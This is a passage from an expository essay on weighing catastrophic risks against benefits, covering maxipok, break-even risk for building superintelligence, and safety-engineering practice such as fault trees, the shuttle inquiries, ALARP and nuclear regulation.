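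MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish people never tire of acquiring things, and that others might spend their fortunes pursuing a mistaken idea of the good, for example by building endless temples to a favourite god. An immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed his mind. These possibilities seem realistic enough to make convergence doubtful, though they don't show it is unlikely.

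Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and that most futures without a catastrophe come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people in an unspoiled natural world. It seems foolish to give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% risk of extinction, which suggests that the utopia already has much of the value a future could have.

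But the limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, yet high enough that the world isn't close to it already. Even if goodness has a limit, badness may not, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then differ enormously in value instead of forming a cluster, and making one less terrible could be the best thing anyone could do. If the worst futures were bad enough, even a tiny chance of them would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who held this view might have to favour extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

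The last argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a future without it is comparatively worthless. The evidence is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints that a few experiences might be far better than the rest. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

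They have a stronger objection that holds even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the others. Different groups may control different parts of the future. If one group controls 30% of the resources and uses them in the best way, and everyone else's uses are nearly worthless, the future has about 30% of its possible value. Raising that group's share to 33% would make the future a tenth better without changing the chance of extinction. This objection to maxipok is weaker if thousands of groups divide the resources, because it may then be hard for anyone to change the average much.

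Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is true, and that futures otherwise vary smoothly in value, should expect many futures of middling value. One reply is that she should give Dichotomy extra weight, because the best futures might be far better if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi answer that she would then have to give even more weight to still more extreme theories, and the sum might not converge.

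### Effects that last

Someone could defend maxipok without assuming Dichotomy by arguing that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Empires and ideologies have come and gone, so a somewhat worse constitution today might make no difference in a million years.

This argument supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If dictatorships can be permanent, it is hard to see why a merely mediocre constitution couldn't be permanent too. Someone who doubts that institutions can last should therefore not count permanent dictatorship as a possible existential catastrophe, and should try to prevent only the end of civilisation. MacAskill and Assadi add that if AI systems killed everyone and carried on by themselves, a civilisation that humans had started would still exist. Under this rule, preventing such a takeover would not be a priority.

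MacAskill and Assadi also think permanent institutions are plausible. AI systems that enforce a constitution could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and check that their goals had not changed. If groups settle other star systems, the distances may make each one so easy to defend that the first division of territory lasts indefinitely. They consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. That is a judgment about technologies nobody has built, but defenders of maxipok have to make one too.

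### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his online forum posts, therefore objects to calling it false. A rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might follow.

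He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible, on which most lasting changes for the worse would reduce the future's value by more than 90%. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, which anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent. He complains, too, that showing that better actions exist doesn't tell people how to find them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking for decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as those about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space. But few people could say whether a particular law would change the future's value by 0.1% or not at all.

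The rule-of-thumb defence works well for someone choosing what to study. She can't estimate the trajectory impact of every possible career, and avoiding extinction is a goal that people with very different values can share. The defence works less well for governments considering a single proposal, as in the world-government case. They already know that the proposal would make authoritarian control permanent, so a rule of thumb is no reason to ignore that.

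### The break-even risk

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is a case where the choice plainly affects both the danger and the good outcomes. Let W be the value of waiting, which here means never building it, and let S be the value of building it successfully. If building it leads to catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe is worth 0, building is better when

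(1 − p)S > W, or p < 1 − W ÷ S.

The break-even probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − W/S, where W is the value of waiting and S is the value of success. If success is worth twice as much as waiting, the break-even risk is 50%, and if success is worth only 1% more, it is about 1%. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can still disagree about whether to build it, because they value success differently relative to waiting. Leaving out the benefits amounts to assuming that S equals W, which makes the break-even risk zero.

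The break-even risk also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe is worth −L instead of 0, the break-even risk falls to (S − W) ÷ (S + L). For example, if S is 100, W is 50 and L is 100, it falls from 50% to 25%.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Some other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

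His paper contrasts sharply with maxipok. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts the interests of existing people but not future generations. He also limits the paper to what he calls mundane considerations, setting aside questions such as the moral status of digital minds and whether we live in a simulation.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

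Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. It gives these break-even risks:

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The 97% follows from the assumption that success would make people's remaining lives 35 times as long, not from an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is. The figure falls if people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in later models, the break-even risk for launching immediately rather than never is about 44%.

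Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and efforts to change the date would have other effects. For example, a badly designed pause could drive research into secret military programmes or become permanent.

### When to launch

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's first model of timing, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die at the usual rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%) and m₁ the rate after success (about 0.07%). Let r be the rate at which the risk declines, so that after t years it is e^(−rt) times its original level. Rearranging his solution shows that waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above

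(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle row, once the risk is down to 19%, waiting another year would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would otherwise have had an 81% chance of a very long life. The two effects are about equal, so further waiting gains nothing on average. When the initial risk is high, the longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting isn't worth the deaths if progress is slow, and there is soon little risk left to reduce if it is fast.

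Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions to the model. Diminishing returns to extra years of life favour somewhat longer delays. Better lives after success favour shorter delays, and so does giving priority to the badly off, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

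Bostrom also lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system and can experiment on it, so a pause just before release is worth more than an equal delay earlier. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The best plan is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than on a fixed date. People who look for failures therefore help to decide when the benefits can begin.

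### People and preferences left out of the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the exclusion of future generations. He calls Bostrom's statement about the person-affecting perspective a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions by saying he was only exploring one point of view.

The exclusion makes an enormous difference. Suppose that without superintelligence, humanity would survive for another million years at its present population. That is about a million years of future life for each person now living. If superintelligence would add nothing to those future lives but could prevent all of them by causing extinction, the break-even risk is

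1 − 1,000,040 ÷ 1,001,400,

or about 0.14%. The benefits to people alive today have not changed, but they are now a tiny part of what is at stake.

However, future generations could also benefit from superintelligence. If success made each year of their lives 10% more valuable, the break-even risk would rise from 0.14% to about 9%. So even someone who cares mostly about the distant future can't settle the question from the size of the loss alone. She can also wait, and since most of those million years would remain after a century of safety research, even a small reduction in risk would justify a long delay. Bostrom's own earlier work reached that conclusion.

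Excluding future people biases a decision towards building, just as excluding benefits biases it against building. Bostrom states the exclusion clearly, and his paper's subtitle refers to "existing people", so the charge of deniability seems harsh. But people can easily repeat a figure like 97% without its assumptions, as newspapers did with the worst case for swine flu.

Häggström also argues that the model measures wellbeing and mostly ignores what people want. Many people care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours delay, may roughly cancel young people's concern for their grandparents. But concern for relatives doesn't include the wish for there to be people in a thousand years.

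Finally, Häggström says that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weak here, because a patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. A higher life expectancy doesn't give anyone the right to impose the risk, and Bostrom's formula can't be used to determine who has that right.

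### Greater wealth or longer lives

The economist Charles Jones compares the same kinds of gains and losses in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). He uses a standard economic model to ask how much existential risk a society should accept for faster economic growth.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction. Judging by the value that people in the United States put on safety, a year of life there is worth about six times a year's consumption. As people grow richer they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop using the AI. The timing depends on γ, Jones's measure of risk aversion, which plays the same role as Weitzman's η.

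If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. Their consumption rises 55-fold, and they accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption, so it gives a break-even probability. He considers growth of 10% a year and an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes unlimited. In either case, AI might also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

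| Aversion to risk (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, unlimited consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1% because the value of a year of life has a ceiling, as in Weitzman's utility function. On a scale where death is worth 0, a year is worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7. If consumption stayed the same without AI, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6 ÷ 7, or 14%. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which raises the discounted average value of a year to 6.5. This lowers the break-even risk to 1 − 6.5 ÷ 7, or 7.1%.

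Longer lives don't lose their value in this way, because they add years instead of making each year more luxurious. This explains much of the difference between the break-even risks in Jones's table and Bostrom's 97%. One version of Bostrom's model also has diminishing returns, but they apply to extra years and are fairly mild. So a government setting a limit on risk needs to know what kind of benefits to expect, as well as how large. With γ at 2 or more, an AI that would only make people richer justifies a risk of a few percent, whereas one that doubles life expectancy could justify a risk of more than 25%.

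Caring more about the future doesn't always mean accepting less risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would also live longer and their gains count for more, as well as their losses. Part of this result comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, he finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

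Jones doesn't claim to have found the right level of risk. He notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table shows. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds the possibility of pausing for safety research and of economic growth from other sources during the pause. Both make waiting more valuable, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

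### Spending money to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. This choice hardly changes the benefits of AI, because income in the model doesn't depend on safety spending. People only give up some consumption to pay for safety.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. How much people should spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from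 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations. The uncertainty about effectiveness matters because nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars would reduce the risk.

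Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the distant future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

Ignoring good outcomes is easier to justify in this spending decision than in the decision whether to build, but the size of the upside still matters. In Jones's main example, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 20.2% of output if each life after AI is worth $15 million instead of $10 million, perhaps because people live longer. MacAskill and Assadi's formula includes this effect through K_b in the existential impact, since a given reduction in risk is worth more if a future without catastrophe would be better.

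Ignoring the benefits of AI can therefore make people too reluctant to build it, because they see nothing to gain, and also too reluctant to pay for safety, because they underestimate what a catastrophe would destroy. An official deciding whether to fund a new testing laboratory can often avoid spending too little on safety by making a rough minimum estimate of what is at stake, since the value of present lives alone may justify the money. If she is considering delaying AI by a year instead, she also needs to estimate what people would lose by waiting.

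## How safety engineering brings benefits back in

Safety engineers have long separated the study of failure from the decision to go ahead. Their standard methods leave benefits out, and some of their employers keep them away from budgets and deadlines. The rules for turning their findings into decisions usually do consider benefits, though sometimes only some of them.

### Tracing failures forwards and backwards

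Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a system. Engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, how likely each failure is, and how that failure would affect the whole system.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, gives the example of two amplifiers working side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure disabled the system, the chance of losing it would be about 2 in 1,000. But in 90% of failures the amplifier stops and the other one carries on. Another 5% are short circuits, which disable the system. The last 5% cover 28 rarer modes, which the analysts cautiously assume also disable the system. The chance that a single failure disables the system is then 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the first estimate. Half of this lower figure comes from the assumption about the rarer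 modes.

This method examines one failure at a time, so it misses what happens when both amplifiers stop. A fault tree can include such combinations. It starts with one undesired event and works backwards to its causes. The engineer joins causes with an "or" gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and with an "and" gate if all of them must occur together.

Another of the handbook's examples is a motor that receives fuel through two parallel pipes, each with two valves in a row. Suppose every valve has a 1% chance of sticking closed and a 1% chance of sticking open, independently of the others. The motor gets no fuel if a valve sticks closed in one pipe *and* a valve sticks closed in the other. For small probabilities, an "or" gate means adding and an "and" gate means multiplying, so the chance is about

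(0.01 + 0.01) × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.0004.

The tree also shows which combinations of valve failures stop the motor. There are four, which engineers call minimal cut sets, and each consists of one valve from each pipe. If contaminated fuel also has a 0.1% chance of jamming all four valves shut, one event can stop the motor by itself, and the total probability of failure rises to about 0.0014. Filtering the fuel would remove about 70% of that risk, while valves that failed only when dirt jammed them would remove only about 30%.

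A different undesired event needs a different tree. Nobody can shut off the fuel if both valves in either pipe stick open, which has a probability of about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Leaving contamination aside, the two trees give these figures:

| Design | Chance of no fuel | Chance that nobody can shut off the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| One pipe | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two pipes | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

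The second pipe makes a loss of fuel 50 times less likely, but it doubles the chance that fuel keeps flowing when it should stop. Neither tree shows which failure matters more. Stamatelatos and colleagues rate the loss of fuel as worse, which makes sense for a spacecraft that needs its engine to get home. For a school boiler, an engineer would probably rate fuel that keeps flowing as worse.

### Why the methods leave benefits out

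A failure mode table has no column for benefits. A fault tree contains only events that help cause the undesired event, so the tree for a power cut would be the same whether the generator supplied an operating theatre or a vending machine.

Stamatelatos and colleagues give three practical reasons for focusing on failure. First, people agree more easily about failure than about success. Buyers who want an aircraft to fly high, fast and far with a heavy load may argue for years about whether the final compromise was a success, but they will agree that a crash is a failure. Second, success is usually a matter of degree, so it is hard to represent as a set of events that either happen or don't. Third, studying failure takes less work. Analysts of the Minuteman nuclear missile covered its main dangers with three fault trees, whereas modeling the various definitions of success for a complex system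 can take several hundred models.

Engineers can convert a fault tree into a "success tree", but success then means only that the undesired event does not happen. For example, if the undesired event is an accidental missile launch, a missile that cannot launch at all counts as a success.

Fault trees can still reveal wasted precautions. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10% to 20% of the basic causes contribute significantly to the undesired event, and some users have cut the resources they devote to precautions by as much as 40% without making the event more likely. They didn't need to know anything about benefits to do this. But a tree includes only the causes that the analyst considered realistic, and people are poor at noticing missing branches, as the 1978 experiment with car faults showed. Anyone who drops a precaution because it looks unimportant in the tree is assuming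 that the tree is complete.

### Keeping safety staff away from the schedule

An organisation that wants to go ahead with a project can stop asking for risk estimates that might be unwelcome. Early in the Apollo programme, somebody calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. The result was unacceptably low, and according to Stamatelatos and colleagues it discouraged NASA from calculating such risks until after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

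The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into *Challenger*, found that a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA to wait. After NASA managers objected, a senior Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its advice. Nobody had invited a NASA safety representative to the discussion. The commission also found that safety staff at two NASA centres worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. It recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes that reported directly to the head of the agency.

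Seventeen years later, foam from a fuel tank damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards, be the only body able to grant exceptions, and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

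Warwick reported in the aviation magazine *Flight International* that board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also blamed the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders for putting the agency under strain, and found that NASA had come to judge its success by lower costs and punctual launches, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

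The case for separation is compatible with valuing schedules. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a shuttle. A manager who launches anyway will look right 99 times out of 100, but if she delays, she will certainly have to explain why. She therefore has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of launching. An engineer with no responsibility for the schedule doesn't have that reason, but may be too cautious because delays have no consequences for the engineer.

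The board did not ask this engineer whether the shuttle was worth flying. It marked 15 of its recommendations to be completed before flights resumed, although never flying again would have been safer. It also wanted managers to keep checking that any risk they added to meet a deadline was acceptable, and whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the flight's purpose.

NASA soon had to make such a judgment about the Hubble Space Telescope. In 2004 the agency's administrator cancelled the last repair mission because of the danger to the crew, and astronomers protested at what they would lose. A new administrator restored the mission in 2006, and it flew in 2009 with a second shuttle ready to rescue the crew. The telescope's value was a good reason to look for a safer way to fly the mission, though it did not change the estimate of the danger.

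### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, treats this as equivalent to keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In 1949 the Court of Appeal explained that an employer should weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

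HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts the ALARP test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which people adopt a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, they must adopt it unless its costs far exceed its benefits. The "benefits" are the deaths and injuries prevented, not the gains from the activity itself.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so over the plant's 25-year life the expected value of preventing the deaths is

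20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

Adding the injuries brings the total to about £9,300. HSE thinks a cost more than 10 times the benefit would probably be grossly disproportionate in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the danger. A precaution that cost £50,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company might still have to install it.

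The multiplier has no fixed value. HSE reports that its nuclear specialists started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. When an analyst starts from a best estimate, the multiplier is an open safety margin of the kind Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted. But HSE also encourages cautious inputs. If an important figure could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost slightly above the limit does not convince HSE that a measure is too expensive to require, unless the company has already used the extreme value. At the chemical plant, the company might then have to spend as much as £280,000, or 30 times the best estimate of the harm.

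Some lost benefits count as costs in this calculation. If a precaution slows the plant down, the company may count the lost production. But HSE does not let it count costs that fall on other people. If making a power station safer also made it less reliable, the power company could count its lost sales, but not the trouble its customers had without electricity.

### Risks that no benefit can justify

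ALARP defines how far an employer should reduce a risk, but some risks may be too high even after every reasonable precaution. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives approximate limits for a person's yearly risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's judgment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases |
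| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable in return for benefits, if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

HSE proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance of a single accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 people or more.

The limit in the top row of the table seems to apply regardless of good outcomes. HSE justifies it on grounds of fairness, because everyone has a right to some protection however much other people would gain. This reason has little to do with ruin, since a country can survive the death of one worker. HSE still lets firefighters and other rescuers exceed the limit for a short time, because they are saving lives.

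The limits also rarely determine whether a risk is acceptable. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related industries died at work. Both rates are far below the limit for workers, in the range where HSE expects people to accept risks for jobs, cheaper goods, convenience, or supplies of power, food and water. HSE adds that electricity carries a risk of death of about one in a million per year, but saves many more lives through heating, lighting and medical equipment. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the general approach as balancing safety against the benefits that people would otherwise forgo.

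HSE's advice on housing shows how the cost of refusing can change a limit. HSE advises planners against most new homes near a chemical plant if the residents would face a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million. This limit is ten times stricter than the general one for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses is relatively cheap, whereas making existing ones safer is expensive. This may be true where builders can use another site, but it is less convincing in a town with nowhere else to build.

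### Three tests for radiation

In radiation protection, benefits are considered earlier, before anyone tries to reduce the risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, has three principles. Justification requires any new source of exposure to do more good than harm. Optimisation requires keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third principle sets a fixed limit on each person's dose from regulated sources.

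The commission considers it unjustified to add radioactive material to toys or jewellery, because the benefit is trivial. For justified practices, it recommends dose limits of 1 millisievert a year for the public and an average of 20 a year for workers. It sets no dose limit for patients, because they receive the benefit themselves and a limit might keep them from getting a treatment they need.

The test of justification covers more than radiation, since a new power station's benefits and most of its costs have nothing to do with radiation. The commission recognises that radiation specialists can't assess all this alone. It asks only that the net benefit be positive, and leaves the search for the best alternative to others. A practice with a small net benefit can therefore pass even if an alternative would do far more good.

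To compare doses with HSE's limits, regulators need an estimate of risk per unit of dose. They generally assume that no dose is completely safe and that the chance of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 5 percentage points per 1,000 millisieverts.

| Yearly dose | Millisieverts | Added chance of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for workers | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| UK average from all sources | 2.6 | 1 in 7,700 |
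| Limit for the public | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| UK target for the public near nuclear sites | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit for workers and the target for nuclear sites correspond to the top and bottom of HSE's tolerable range. The target is now part of a political argument about whether British nuclear regulation is too cautious.

### Britain's dispute over nuclear safety

In 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton proposed a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation. It complained that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible (Nuclear Engineering International). It also thought the industry neglected the risks of inaction. The taskforce's view had some support from the courts. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called the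 gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. It calls the target of 0.02 millisieverts overly conservative and says that regulators impose expensive upgrades with no health benefits. Strictly, the claim of no health benefits conflicts with the proportional model of risk, which the government intends to keep. On that model, reducing the yearly dose of 100,000 people by 0.02 millisieverts would prevent one death every ten years. At HSE's 2003 value of about £2.7 million for preventing a death from cancer, the reduction would be worth only about £270,000 a year. If an upgrade costs tens of millions of pounds a year, the government is right to object, even though the health benefit isn't zero.

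Two of the proposed reforms would bring wider benefits into nuclear safety in different ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, decide how much risk is tolerable. Ministers could then consider electricity supplies and the climate when they set the standard, and inspectors would only apply it. The UK government also plans to let the nuclear safety regulator consider national security, climate and economic growth. This would give inspectors some of the mixed responsibilities that the *Columbia* board wanted to remove. This second reform could help in cases that no standard foresees, but the first seems the safer way to count benefits.

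39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a legal commentary, examines how much the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, criticises the government for downplaying safety risks and never comparing nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. If Stirling and Johnstone are right about the alternatives, delaying a nuclear plant sacrifices much less than the full value of its electricity, because another source could supply most of it.

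In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

### Child seats on aircraft

Giving up a benefit can lead people to do something more dangerous instead. In the United States, children under two may fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. When United Airlines Flight 232 crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the crew told parents to put the four lap children on the floor, and one of them died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, then asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a proper restraint for every child.

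The FAA encouraged parents to use child seats but declined to require them, and formally dropped the idea of a requirement in 2005. Its main reason was that parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile than flying.

In 2003, Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that requiring child seats on planes would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. Extra road deaths would cancel this out if somewhere between 5% and 10% of the families switched to driving. If road deaths rise in proportion to the number of families who switch, 2% switching would cause about 0.1 to 0.2 deaths a year, and the rule would save lives overall. With 20% switching, the extra road deaths would rise to between 0.8 and 1.6 a year, and the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented.

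They also found that the rule would be very expensive even if nobody switched. Each extra dollar a family paid for a round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 a trip, preventing one death would cost about $1.3 billion, or 130 times the usual American figure of $10 million.

The safety board did not accept that families would switch from flying to driving in dangerous numbers. Its 2004 analysis reported no clear statistical relationship between people moving from air to road and highway accidents. The challenge is fair because the FAA's argument depends on how families respond to prices, and airlines could keep more of them flying by selling cheap seats for infants. But the analysis is weak evidence that no relationship exists, since an effect of one death a year would be almost impossible to detect among the roughly 40,000 people who died on American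 roads each year.

Both agencies wanted to prevent deaths, and a fault tree for the aircraft could have shown how a child might die in a crash. To know whether the rule would save lives, they also had to know how much families wanted to visit grandparents and how they would travel if flying became more expensive. Nobody in this dispute had to put a value on the visits themselves.

### Learning from what goes right

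The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks safety specialists go wrong earlier, by studying only failures. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he called the usual approach "Safety-I", in which specialists try to make sure that as few things as possible go wrong. If an operation fails once in 10,000 times, they investigate the failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel argued that successes and failures mostly come from the same source, people adjusting their work to conditions the rules don't cover. In his alternative, "Safety-II", specialists study everyday work and try to make sure that as many things as possible go right.

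He is right that failures alone are poor evidence about causes. Suppose an investigator finds that nurses skipped a check before 80% of accidents. The investigator also needs to know how often nurses skip it on ordinary shifts, which accident reports don't show. If that figure is also 80%, there is no sign that skipping the check matters, but if it is only 10%, skipping it probably matters a great deal.

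Before *Challenger*'s fatal launch, people discussing the shuttle's seals looked only at the flights on which seals had been damaged. They saw no clear link with temperature, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. Leaving out the flights without damage had made a launch in near-freezing weather look safer than it was.

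But successes can mislead too. Shuttles kept landing safely despite damaged seals or foam strikes, and managers came to treat both problems as acceptable. The managers needed to study more closely how near those flights had come to disaster.

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls Hollnagel's Safety-I a caricature. She argues that engineers in aviation and similar industries don't wait for accidents, but analyse how a design is supposed to work and build in safeguards before anyone uses it. She also thinks it is dangerous to rely on workers to adapt, because an adjustment that makes sense to one worker may defeat a safeguard elsewhere that she doesn't know about. Leveson's description fits the fault trees for the Minuteman missile, but Hollnagel's is closer to the practice in many hospitals, where safety staff spend much of their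 time on reports of things that have already gone wrong.

There is little evidence that Safety-II prevents accidents. Most studies come from health care and describe how staff cope with difficult conditions, but don't measure whether fewer patients are harmed, partly because the effect would be hard to detect. If an operation failed once in 10,000 times and Safety-II halved that rate, researchers would need nearly half a million operations with Safety-II, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Hospitals therefore have no strong reason yet to replace their investigations of failures, but comparing each accident with a sample of ordinary shifts would take little effort and make those investigations more reliable.

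## How insurers price losses without counting their customers' gains

An engineer leaves benefits out of a fault tree because they don't help her find failures, but an insurer leaves out its customers' benefits because it gets no share of them. It collects a premium and pays a claim if something goes wrong.

### The insurer's side of the bargain

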